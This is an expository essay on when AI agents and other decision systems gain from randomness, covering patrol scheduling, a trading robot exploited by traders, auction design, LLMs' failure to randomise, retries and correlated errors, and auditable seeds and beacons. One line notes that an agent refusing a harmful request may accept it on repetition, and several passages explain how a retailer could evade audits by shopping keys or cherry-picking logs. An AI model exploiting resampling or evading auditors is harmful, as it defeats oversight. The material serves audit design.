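Los Angeles International Airport began using software called ARMOR in 2007. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), the software randomises the checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols inside the terminals.

*AI for Social Impact* (2020), written by the group that developed ARMOR, explains how the software sets patrol probabilities. Airport safety experts estimated what an attacker would gain and the defenders would lose from each kind of successful attack, and the group linked these values to the number of lives at stake. The software then looks for the probabilities that work best against an attacker who has observed them and chooses the best response to them. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Unlike the guard's game, it does not require one side's loss to equal the other's gain. *Stackelberg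 vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) notes legitimate doubts about whether this model suits every case. An attacker may not have watched long enough to learn the probabilities.

The airport police kept using ARMOR for ten years after internal evaluations. Other agencies adopted similar systems, including one that has scheduled US air marshals since 2009 and another for Coast Guard patrols in ports such as Boston and New York. This suggests that security agencies think random schedules are worth the trouble, but it does not show that the schedules prevent attacks. *AI for Social Impact* acknowledges that ARMOR was especially hard to evaluate because attacks are rare.

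Randomizing patrols doesn't have to make the police less accountable, because the software can store each schedule and a supervisor can compare it with where the officers went.

### The traders who beat a pricing robot

In late 2007, two Norwegian day traders who did not know each other found the same weakness in a robot on the Oslo stock exchange. The robot belonged to Timber Hill, a broker that specialised in automated trading. The robot offered to buy and sell certain shares all day so that the firm could profit from the gap between its buying and selling prices.

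Norway's Supreme Court explained the weakness in its judgment (Norges Høyesterett, 2012). Whenever someone bought shares from the robot, it raised both of its prices, and a small purchase moved them just as a large one did.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot buys at 99 kroner and sells at 100, and that each trade moves both prices by 1. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100. The trader then buys ten more at 101, ten at 102, ten at 103 and ten at 104, which brings the total cost to 104,100 kroner. The robot now buys at 104. The trader sells it 520 shares at that price and, after the robot lowers its prices, another 520 at 103. The trader receives 107,640 kroner, for a profit of 3,540.

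The real traders also did this in reverse, by pushing the price down before buying shares back. It worked because few others were trading these shares. Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances and the other with 30. Their gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, although they sometimes lost money. The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares. According to slides from the financial regulator (Falkenberg Kjøde, 2010, in *Robotsaken*), the exchange examined well over 100 cases.

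A court convicted both traders in 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences, but an appeal court acquitted them the next year. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two. All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the ban on market manipulation, but the majority thought, with some doubt, that the traders should not be punished. Experts had testified that the market generally accepted such trading, and the traders had acted openly and done little harm to anyone else. The majority also thought a firm might reasonably decide that exploitable software was cheaper than perfect software, and was wary of punishing investors who adapt to such software.

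The dissenting judges replied that the traders had repeatedly created artificial prices purely for profit. They also noted that a human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, whereas the robot kept trading for months.

The case shows that a predictable rule can be expensive and that the law may not protect the firm that uses one. It does not show that random behaviour would have helped much. If the robot had moved its prices by a random amount that averaged 1 krone, the traders would have made about the same profit over many attempts. The robot's mistake was to treat a purchase of ten shares like one of 1,000. Correcting that mistake was the better remedy, and the judgment records that Timber Hill did stop adjusting its prices this way.

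### Auctions that end at a random time

Randomness is a more natural remedy when the weakness is a known deadline. Many stock exchanges set their closing prices by auction. They collect orders for several minutes, then execute them together at the price that lets the most shares trade. If everyone knows exactly when the auction ends, a manipulator can place a large order in the last seconds, too late for anyone to respond.

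Hong Kong tried a closing auction with a fixed deadline from May 2008 to March 2009. According to *Sniping to Manipulate Closing Prices in Call Auctions* (Suen and Wan, 2010), a trader placed an order to sell more than 4.7 million HSBC shares two seconds before the deadline on 9 March 2009, and the price fell from HK$37 to HK$33. The next morning it was back at HK$37.25. Last-second attacks were more common on days when certain derivatives expired, because their payouts depended on the closing price.

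The auction's deadline was one problem, and another was that it accepted orders at anything from a ninth of the market price to nine times that price. Before and after the experiment, Hong Kong used a procedure it called "random closing", which took the median of five prices recorded at fixed times. Comparing the auction with that procedure therefore provides little evidence about random endings.

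An auction with a random ending makes such attacks risky. Suppose it ends at a random moment in a two-minute window, and other traders need five seconds to respond to an unexpected order. An order placed during the window has only about a 4% chance (5/120) of arriving in the last five seconds before the close. Otherwise, it either leaves others time to respond or misses the auction.

*Does Random Auction Ending Curb Stock Price Manipulation?* (2023) examined three markets that introduced random endings. Abrupt price changes at the end of the auction became less likely, volatility fell, and order data from one exchange confirmed that traders had changed when they placed orders. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) found in a theoretical model that a random closing time encourages a strategic trader to place orders earlier. Hauser, Kamara and Shurki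 report in *The effects of randomizing the opening time* that random opening times on the Tel Aviv exchange reduced excess volatility and price distortion, especially on days when derivatives expired.

A random ending does not always prevent fears of manipulation, however. On 3 August 2026, India introduced a closing auction that ends at a random moment in its last two minutes. According to Outlook Business' *Sebi asks brokers to accept orders in first 5 minutes*, most domestic traders and retail investors stayed away, and the thin trading led to unusual price movements and fears of manipulation. The regulator has refused to scrap the auction.

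The only random element in these auctions is the closing time. The exchange still matches orders by a fixed rule, so anyone with the orders and the closing time can check the price.

### How disclosure can encourage randomness

Publishing an agent's past actions can make it easier to exploit, which gives it a reason to randomise. The classic example is the insider in Huddart, Hughes and Levine's *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (2001), who knows what a share is worth and has to disclose each trade after making it. The insider trades over several rounds with market makers, who set prices without being able to tell the insider's orders from those of ordinary investors.

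Suppose the insider followed a fixed formula and bought 100 shares for every dollar by which the share was underpriced. As soon as the insider disclosed a purchase of 500 shares, everyone would conclude that the share was underpriced by $5. The price would jump, and the insider could make no further profit. The insider therefore adds a random amount to each order:

order = βₙ × (true value − market's estimate) + random noise

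Here βₙ sets how strongly the insider trades on the information in round n. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Mandatory Disclosure in Oligopolistic Market Making*, extend the model and give formulas for both parts. With N rounds, the noise accounts for this share of the variance of the order in round n:

(N − n) / (N − n + 1)

With four rounds, the shares of noise are 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0. The insider adds the most noise in the first round, when there are more future profits to protect, and none in the last. Sometimes the noise outweighs the information, and the insider sells stock that is worth more than its price.

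Disclosure still benefits other investors. If market makers compete perfectly, it halves the insider's expected profit and the effect of each order on the price, compared with the standard model without disclosure. It also moves the price toward the true value faster.

The case for randomness in an agent depends largely on who sees its record. If the retailer published every refund decision the next day, fraudsters could quickly learn which claims its agent never checks, and the retailer would have good reason to check at random. But the insider adds noise to mislead the people the disclosure is meant to inform. The retailer can avoid this conflict by giving its auditor the full log and publishing only totals. Trading rules similarly let supervisors, but not rivals, request a firm's detailed order records.

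### Why ordinary sampling is not a mixed strategy

A language model that samples its output is stochastic, but its probabilities come from its training and the temperature, not from what an opponent stands to gain. Suppose a model acts as the guard and gives "larger" a score 2 points higher than "smaller". At temperature 1, the softmax formula gives it an 88% chance of protecting the larger target, for a worst-case expected loss of 0.88. The correct 75% would require a temperature of about 1.82. At temperature 3, this loss would exceed 1, so a fixed choice would be better. A small change in the instructions might change the scores and require a different temperature.

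In practice, models are often much less random than this. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the stated probability was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. At 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 trials, and raising its temperature to the maximum made almost no difference. The models often described the correct strategy but failed to follow it. In one task, the correct strategy was to choose gene A 40% of the time. All five models tested calculated this rate but almost never chose A.

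The problem persists in newer models. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on a game with imaginary payments in which Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right. In one version, Row gets $80 if the choices are Top and Left, $20 if they are Bottom and Right, and $10 otherwise. Column gets $20 whenever Row gets $10, and $10 otherwise. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left one time in eight.

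The large prize drew the models to Top, which they played in 95% to 99.7% of replies when they reasoned before answering. In an earlier experiment, 96% of people did the same. An opponent who expected Top could always play Right and earn nearly $20 a round instead of the equilibrium $15, while the model would earn about $10 instead of $18.75. Several models calculated the correct probabilities but still chose one action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it ought to flip a coin, then added, "But since I have to pick one," and picked Top.

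Averages can hide an agent's predictability. In a version of the game where both of Row's actions were equally attractive, Gemma 4 chose whichever option came first in all 1,440 replies. Because Foster had varied the order of the options, Gemma 4 chose each action half the time overall, as it would have with perfect mixing. An opponent who knew the order could have predicted every move, even though the temperature was 1. An agent that uses random sampling can therefore be hard for an auditor to rerun exactly and still be easy to exploit.

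Showing the models their earlier choices did not help much. When Foster asked for an even mix and showed each model its own record, five of the six switched actions from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time. Their overall mix was about even, but an opponent could predict the next choice from the last one.

The models did much better with a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The table gives the average error, which is the difference in percentage points between the correct probability and how often the model chose the action. Foster told the models which probability to use in the first two columns of figures, but they had to work it out from the game in the last.

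| Model | Told the probability, no tool | Told the probability, with tool | Playing the game, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

Even a perfect randomiser would show an error of about 1 to 2.5 points in these tests by chance, so with the tool, every model could follow a probability it was given. In the game, however, some models did not always use the tool. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions in the versions with larger prizes. Nemotron used it in 94% of those decisions but often chose the wrong probabilities. Against Gemini, Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron, an opponent could earn an estimated 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff. Against Haiku and Luna, Foster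 found no clear gain for the opponent.

These are mostly smaller, cheaper models, and stronger ones may do better. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that prompts could push stronger models towards random play, especially by telling them that it was the equilibrium, but the ability was "neither consistent nor robust". Training may be part of the cause. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that models were better at random choice before the training that turns them into assistants.

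Unplanned variation also helps attackers, because an agent that rejects a harmful request once may accept it if they keep repeating it.

When the right probabilities are known, Foster suggests giving the model those probabilities and a random-number tool. The retailer could go further and take the decision away from the model. For every claim of up to $200, ordinary code would draw a number between 0 and 1, send the claim to staff if the number was below 0.25, and log the number. The rest of the agent could be deterministic. An auditor could confirm that staff saw the right claims and check the draws as a whole. Out of 10,000 claims, the code should normally select between about 2,415 and 2,585. A count well outside that range would suggest a fault or tampering.

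## Variety across repeated attempts and across copies of an agent

Variation can also be useful when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. An agent that varies may succeed on a second attempt after failing on the first, and its copies are less likely to all fail at once. Losing these benefits would be another drawback of determinism under premise 5, but probably a modest one. Sampling from one model often produces less variety than you would expect from its temperature, and a company can give attempts or copies different seeds while keeping every run repeatable.

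### Trying again

Suppose a customer has lost an order number, and the refund agent has to write a database query that finds the order from a misspelt name and part of an address. If each query succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2, that is 67% for five attempts and, as for the customer who kept asking for goodwill credit, 89% for ten.

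A deterministic agent that retries a task ten times from the same context writes the same query and fails each time. But most agents can see their failed attempts, so even a deterministic one may try something else. The problem arises when software restarts the task from scratch, for example after a crash.

Joshi and colleagues object that taking the most probable token every time also hides abilities that sampling would reveal. This objection applies more to temperature zero than to determinism. A program could run the model with seeds 1 to 10 on every task and keep the first query that finds an order. On suitable hardware, each seed would produce the same query every time.

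The formula, as *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) states it, applies to a single task. Applying it to an average over many tasks can give results that are much too high. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving each task in one half of a set and no chance of solving any in the other half. Its average success rate is 20%, and applying the formula to that average gives 89% of tasks solved within ten attempts, when the agent would actually solve only about 50%.

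In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a coding model 250 attempts at each of a set of real software problems. The share it solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. If each attempt had had a 15.9% chance of success on every problem, 250 attempts would have solved virtually all of them.

Current agents show the same pattern. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 250 software projects with security flaws to find and repair, without telling them where the flaws were. Each agent made four independent attempts at each project.

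| Model | Success on one attempt | Projects repaired every time | Only sometimes | Never | Success within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 132 | 66 | 52 | 79.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 138 | 44 | 68 | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 92 | 92 | 66 | 73.6% |

The formula would wrongly predict 99% for Opus within four attempts. Opus and Astra differ by only three points on one attempt, but Opus gains more from retries because its results vary between attempts on more projects. Retries help DeepSeek's model even more. Four of its attempts cost about 16 cents and repair more projects than one $3.87 attempt by Astra, provided someone can tell which attempt worked.

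*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that extrapolating beyond the number of attempts observed, for example from four to 100, requires an assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks, no matter how many tasks are tested.

The gains from repeated attempts can also run out. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 solved 29% in one run and 46% in at least one of the 32. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch then gave the model 100 more attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. Better models, however, had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

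### Recognising a success

Retrying the database query is useful because the agent can check whether the order it finds matches the customer's postcode. Many tasks have no such check. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested models that find where to click on a screenshot. At least one of eight samples was correct 5 to 11 percentage points more often than the model's single most probable answer. But picking the sample closest to the others changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points. The correct location often appeared only once or twice among the eight, so agreement between samples was a poor guide.

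The security figures above have a similar limitation. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote attacks and ran them to decide which repairs had worked. A company repairing its own software would not have those attacks, and a repair can stop one attack but not variants of it.

Retries don't help if the first attempt takes effect, as a refund does, so the retailer then needs the agent to succeed every time. *Bank-World* (2026) ran agents eight times on each of 25 banking tasks. In one set-up, an agent using Google's Gemini succeeded at least once on 19 tasks but did not succeed all eight times on any of them. An agent using Anthropic's Opus succeeded at least once on 17 tasks and all eight times on six of those. Gemini would be the better choice for a bank that could detect and discard failed attempts, and Opus for a bank that had to rely on every attempt.

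### How much variety sampling produces

More attempts help only if they differ in substance. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests to a range of models and collected 50 responses to each request from each model at temperature 1. They converted each response into a list of numbers and scored the similarity between lists, with a maximum of 1. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

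Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that this comparison is too easy, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a style. Jiang and colleagues also call it only a reference for the scale. In Schaeffer and colleagues' reanalysis, answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Neither study compared the models with people.

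For someone who wants varied attempts, the dispute matters less than how similar the answers were in the critics' own experiment. Of 750 metaphors about time collected from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river, so drawing more samples would mostly produce more river metaphors. Across 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the researchers could classify. The most effective rewordings of the request, such as telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, reduced that share to about 35%, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A deterministic agent can benefit from rewording too, because each version of the instructions is a new input.

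### A thousand copies of one agent

Suppose 1,000 shops each run a copy of the refund agent, and every day the same new kind of claim reaches all of them. Each copy has a 1% chance of deciding the claim wrongly. The table compares copies that make mistakes independently with copies that all make the same mistakes.

| Copies make mistakes | Average a day | Standard deviation | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
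| Independently | 10 | √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3 | Between 1 and 20 mistakes on nearly every day |
| Together | 10 | 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99 | None on 99 days in 100, and 1,000 on the other |

Because the averages are equal, the difference matters only if the harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. For example, staff who can correct 30 wrong decisions a day will keep up with independent mistakes but leave 970 uncorrected on a day when every copy fails. But 1,000 identical failures are much easier to notice than ten scattered ones, and a single change may fix them all.

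Most groups of copies fall between these extremes. If n copies each err with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two copies' errors, the standard deviation is

√(n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ])

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it from about 3 to about 32. So a large group of copies is at risk of shared mistakes even if any two copies usually err separately.

Determinism increases the correlation between copies less than one might expect, because customers word their claims differently. This correlation is more dangerous when all the copies read the same thing, such as a price feed or a supplier's web page.

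Random sampling also reduces the correlation less than one might expect, because all the copies share the model's systematic errors. If the model misreads a date format 95% of the time, about 950 of 1,000 sampling copies will misread it. Sampling makes a real difference only where the model is undecided, and there it makes it unlikely that the copies will all be wrong or all be right. If the model has a 60% chance of answering a claim wrongly, about 600 sampling copies will do so, compared with all 1,000 copies if they always give the more probable answer. If the chance is 40%, about 400 sampling copies will be wrong, compared with none of the copies that always give the more probable answer.

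### When competitors share an algorithm

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a uniform crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even in normal conditions. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates or use a more accurate algorithm, which gives every firm the same ranking.

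In this invented example, only one of three candidates is good. Recruiters rank that candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70%. When either is wrong, all the wrong orders are equally likely.

| Rankings the firms use | Chance that one of them hires the good candidate |
|---|---|
| One ranking from the algorithm, shared | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% |
| Separate rankings from their own recruiters | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% |
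| Separate, independent rankings from the algorithm | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.775 ≈ 93% |

If the firms share a ranking and its first choice is a mistake, the second firm has to take the ranking's second choice, which is right only half the time. A second set of recruiters, judging independently, finds the good candidate in 70% of such cases.

Each firm still has a reason to use the algorithm. If its rival uses the algorithm, the firm's chance of hiring the good candidate is 42.5% with the algorithm and 40.5% without. If its rival relies on recruiters, the figures are 50.5% and 44%. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm and have a 42.5% chance each, although each would have a 44% chance if both kept their recruiters.

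Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how the rankings behave, some algorithm has this effect however accurate the recruiters are. A good enough algorithm avoids the problem. In the example, the shared ranking beats the recruiters once it is right more than 76% of the time. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, though it did not settle whether the same is true in other models of monoculture. These results are about the total quality of hiring, and a candidate whom every firm rejects may have a separate complaint about fairness.

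The last row of the table is the best case for a stochastic agent. Two firms could use the same algorithm and do better than they would with recruiters, as long as each drew its own ranking. But this assumes that the algorithm's mistakes change from one draw to the next. If a language model consistently undervalues a candidate, a second draw will usually undervalue the candidate too.

### Breaking a tie

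Suppose two copies of the refund agent try to edit the same order record at the same moment. The database rejects both edits, and each copy waits exactly five seconds and tries again. If the copies are deterministic and their inputs are identical, they will keep colliding indefinitely.

*Leader Election*, a set of university lecture notes, gives a short proof about identical computers in a ring that have to choose one of themselves as leader. All of them start in the same state. In each round they send and receive the same messages and do the same calculation, so they finish the round in the same state. If one computer declares itself the leader, all the others do too.

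Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, use random numbers to choose a leader from a group of computers. If *n* computers are still in contention, each volunteers with probability 1/*n*. A single volunteer becomes the leader. If several volunteer, only they continue, and if none do, all of them try again. Two computers need two rounds on average and a large ring needs about 2.44, but there is no upper limit on the number of rounds.

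Early office networks used the same idea. In the network described in *Ethernet* (Metcalfe and Boggs, 1976), many computers shared one cable, and two messages sent at once destroyed each other. After a collision, each sender waited a random time before trying again, and waited longer on average if collisions were frequent. Computers that were only waiting for the cable to become free did not randomise, so they would "pile on together" and collide when a transmission ended.

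The other remedy is to give each computer a unique number and make the one with the highest number the leader. This method is deterministic and always produces a leader.

Language-model agents have the same problem. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model try to collect eight balls in at most ten steps without communicating. A copy got a ball only if the other had not chosen the same one. At temperature zero, the pair never collected all eight. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference, because the labels did not specify which balls each copy should take.

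Sampling helped, but not reliably. If both copies choose from eight balls with the same probabilities, they pick different balls at most 7/8 of the time. The chance of collecting all eight in the minimum of four steps is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27%

Randomness also did harm when both copies had to choose the same ball. The researchers then told each copy to work out whether the task required different choices or the same one, and to use its label to decide which copy did what. At a temperature of 0.7, these instructions raised the success rate at splitting the balls to 99.3%, from 40.7% with an ordinary prompting method. For the one model in this comparison, a label with a rule for using it worked much better than chance alone.

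Copies of a deployed agent nearly always differ in some way, such as their process numbers or the customers they are serving. A developer can prevent ties by including one of these differences in the input and writing a rule that uses it, such as letting the copy with the lower process number edit a shared record first.

### Other models and other seeds

A company could also get variety, though less than one would hope, by using different models, each of which might be deterministic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research found that correlations between human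 forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

If m forecasters make errors of about the same size with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

[1 + (m − 1) ρ] / m

Averaging the forecasts of three models with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance by only 15%, compared with 67% for three independent forecasters.

The security tests were more encouraging. The three leading models each repaired between 193 and 198 of the 250 projects within four attempts, and together they repaired 226. If their failures had been independent, together they would have missed only two or three projects instead of 24. Some of the gain from combining them came from making 12 attempts instead of four. In Epoch AI's mathematics tests, most of the problems that were solved at all were solved by several systems. The main exception was a system with web search, which solved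 14 problems that no other system solved. Giving copies different tools may therefore add more variety than buying models from different companies.

Using several models also makes more work for the company, which has to test each one and keep it available for investigators. Agents built on different models may also have more trouble working together. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), a Gemini agent played a cooperative game with a GPT agent. The Gemini agent recognised that any signalling convention would be arbitrary, but it picked one and described it as natural, even though its partner had no way of knowing which one it had picked.

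Using different seeds is an easier way to get variety. Itai and Rodeh represent each computer's randomness as a list of numbers, and once those lists are fixed, everything the computers do in a synchronised ring is fixed too. The retailer could similarly calculate a seed from the copy's serial number and the number of the attempt. Answers to the same claim could then differ between copies and between attempts, but an auditor who knew both numbers could still rerun any attempt if the model and its arithmetic had not changed. Correcting the misread date format would require a better model or a line of code that converts the dates, whatever the seed.

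## Randomness that an auditor can reproduce

An agent can be unpredictable to outsiders before it acts and reproducible by an auditor afterwards. A company can keep the agent's random seed secret for as long as an opponent could exploit it, then give it to the auditor. For simple random choices in ordinary code, this removes most of the conflict between preventing fraud and keeping decisions checkable. It helps less with a language model's own sampling, because the auditor also needs to run the same model with nearly the same arithmetic.

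### Selecting refunds for review

In the earlier fraud example, the retailer's staff check a random quarter of all claims up to $200. An employee who wants to spare a friend's claim could skip the check and say that the draw went that way, as it does three times in four. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, describe this as a general problem with randomness. Any result that the process could have produced looks legitimate, however unlikely it was. They propose computing every random choice from a recorded seed that the decision-maker cannot influence. For the refunds, a simple version would work like this:

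1. Before the month begins, the retailer generates a secret key of 256 random bits. It sends the auditor a hash of the key, which serves as a commitment.
2. When a claim arrives, the retailer's code combines the key with the claim number to get a seed for that claim.
3. The code turns the seed into a number between 0 and 1, and sends the claim to staff if the number is below 0.25.
4. The code logs the claim number, the draw and what happened next.
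5. At the end of the month, the retailer switches to a new key and gives the auditor the old one. The auditor checks that it matches the hash, then recomputes every draw.

The code can derive the seed with HMAC, a standard function that mixes a key with a message. The same key and message always give the same output, but the output looks random to anyone without the key. The draw is then

draw = (first 64 bits of HMAC(key, claim number)) / 2⁶⁴

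Suppose claim 48213 produces a draw of 0.18, which is below the 0.25 cutoff, so staff should review it. If the log shows a draw of 0.61, or no review, the auditor will find the discrepancy. A fraudster who has read the code and knows the cutoff still can't tell which claims staff will review.

Kroll and colleagues liken a commitment to a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the key from its hash, and the retailer cannot find a different key with the same hash. The key has to be long, because anyone could find a four-digit key by hashing all 10,000 possibilities. If the retailer refuses to produce the key, the auditor can't recompute the draws, but an authority could penalise the retailer and assume the worst, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence.

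The rest of the procedure must leave the retailer no choices either. If an employee can see the draws and pick a claim's number, they will need to try only 1.33 numbers on average to find one that lets a friend's claim escape review. Kroll and colleagues warn that a decision-maker can similarly "shop" for good draws by changing the order in which it handles cases. Brandão (2021), in *Randomness Beacon Applications*, says more generally that public auditing requires a precisely specified deterministic process around the randomness.

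### How the retailer could shop for a key

A commitment stops the retailer from changing its key later, but the retailer could still choose the key dishonestly at the start. Suppose a manager plans to file 50 false claims and knows which numbers the claims will get. The chance that a random key exempts all 50 from review is 0.75⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. A computer could find such a key in seconds by trying random keys. The retailer would then commit to it, and all of the auditor's checks would pass.

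To prevent this, the draw can also depend on a number that nobody knew when the retailer made its commitment. A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes such numbers on a schedule. NIST, the American standards agency, runs a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds, as described in its *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*. Each value has a signature, a time stamp and a hash of the previous value, so even the agency could not change an old value without someone noticing.

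The timing determines who can cheat:

| What the draw depends on | Could a fraudster foresee it? | Could the retailer influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key only | No | Yes, by trying keys before committing to one |
| Beacon value published before the claim | Yes, because the value is public | Yes, by choosing the claim number |
| Beacon value published after the retailer registers the claim | No, but the fraudster could look up the result and withdraw the claim | No |
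| Secret key and a later beacon value | No, and the result stays hidden | No |

The last arrangement is the safest if the retailer commits to its key and registers the claim with an outsider before the beacon value appears.

People also have to trust the beacon. Kroll and colleagues note that some distrust NIST's because of the agency's past links with the National Security Agency. They suggest combining several sources, so that the result is unpredictable as long as at least one is run honestly. But whoever publishes last could wait for the other values and choose their own to get the combination they want. To prevent this, NIST's draft specification has each beacon value include a commitment to the next one. Another option is a beacon run jointly by a network of operators, such as drand, so that no single organisation controls it.

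A verifiable random function lets the retailer prove a single draw without revealing its key. *RFC 9381*, a technical specification by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, describes it as the public-key version of a keyed hash. Only the holder of the secret key can compute the draw for claim 48213, but the holder can supply a short proof that anyone can check with the public key. An earlier draft from the internet standards body IETF (2022) lists uniqueness among the function's security properties, so the retailer can't prove two different draws for the same claim. A customer could therefore check one draw while the key remained in use. The retailer could still try many keys before publishing one, so it would need the beacon as well.

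### The visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which offers about 50,000 immigrants a year permanent residence in the United States. The State Department groups applicants by region, puts each group in random order and takes people from the top of each list. Some applicants suspect favouritism. Winners can face reprisals at home from people who think the visa was a reward for helping the American government. The department also announced incorrect results for the 2012 lottery because of programming errors and lax management.

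Publishing the program would not settle these doubts. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would produce different winners. Publishing the applications would violate the applicants' privacy.

Under the proposed redesign, the State Department would publish a commitment to its software long before the draw, and another to the application data. The seed would come partly from outside the department, perhaps from a public ceremony or from numbers that applicants put on their forms. The department would then publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. This proof would show that the committed software, run on the committed applications, produces the announced winners. Anyone could check it without seeing an application, and a court could order the department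 to open the commitments in a dispute.

Kroll and colleagues call the resulting property procedural regularity, meaning that the same announced rule decided every case. They add that the rule may still be a bad one. The proof also doesn't show that every application was real. Officials could enter invented applicants and, if one of them won, give the visa to whomever they liked. Preventing this requires further checks, like those researchers have designed for electronic voting.

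### Choosing which runs the auditor sees

The retailer can also mislead an auditor by showing only its agent's best runs. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes NoCherry, a system that uses a beacon to prevent this. The retailer would hash the log of every run and register the list of hashes with several independent servers. A beacon value published a few seconds later would select the logs that the retailer must reveal. If the retailer did not produce all of them, it would fail the audit.

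Suppose the retailer has 1,000 logs and must reveal 100 chosen at random. If 50 of the logs contain serious errors, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is over 99%. With ten bad logs the chance is 65%, and with only one it is 10%. Random audits are therefore much more likely to expose widespread problems than isolated ones.

The retailer could cheat by registering the same logs several times, in a different order each time, and presenting only the most favorable draw. With ten bad logs, five secret attempts would raise its chance of escaping detection from 35% to 88%. NoCherry's servers therefore accept only one list under each agreed name. The auditor must also check directly with the servers what the retailer registered, because the retailer could abandon an unlucky draw and blame a technical fault. These protections work if at least one of the servers the auditor relies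 on is honest.

NoCherry can't show that the list was complete. If the retailer left out a run that ended in a payment, the payment company's records might reveal the gap. A run that ended in a refusal leaves no such record, although a customer with a numbered receipt could point out that the number was not on the list.

### Checking a language model's output

The retailer can extend the secret-key method to the agent's own sampling by deriving a separate seed for each call to the model. The auditor can later rerun the calls on the recorded inputs with the same seeds. The rerun reproduces the text exactly only if the arithmetic is also the same, which usually requires batch-invariant kernels or a similar remedy.

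In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service their company built on this principle. Every request specifies the software package, type of GPU, driver version, sampling rule and seed. The operator publishes an encrypted, signed record of each result, and for a limited time anyone can demand a rerun. A committee then repeats the calculation and compares the outputs byte by byte. If the outputs differ, the operator forfeits its deposit. The comparison is simple only because the request fixes so much of the environment.

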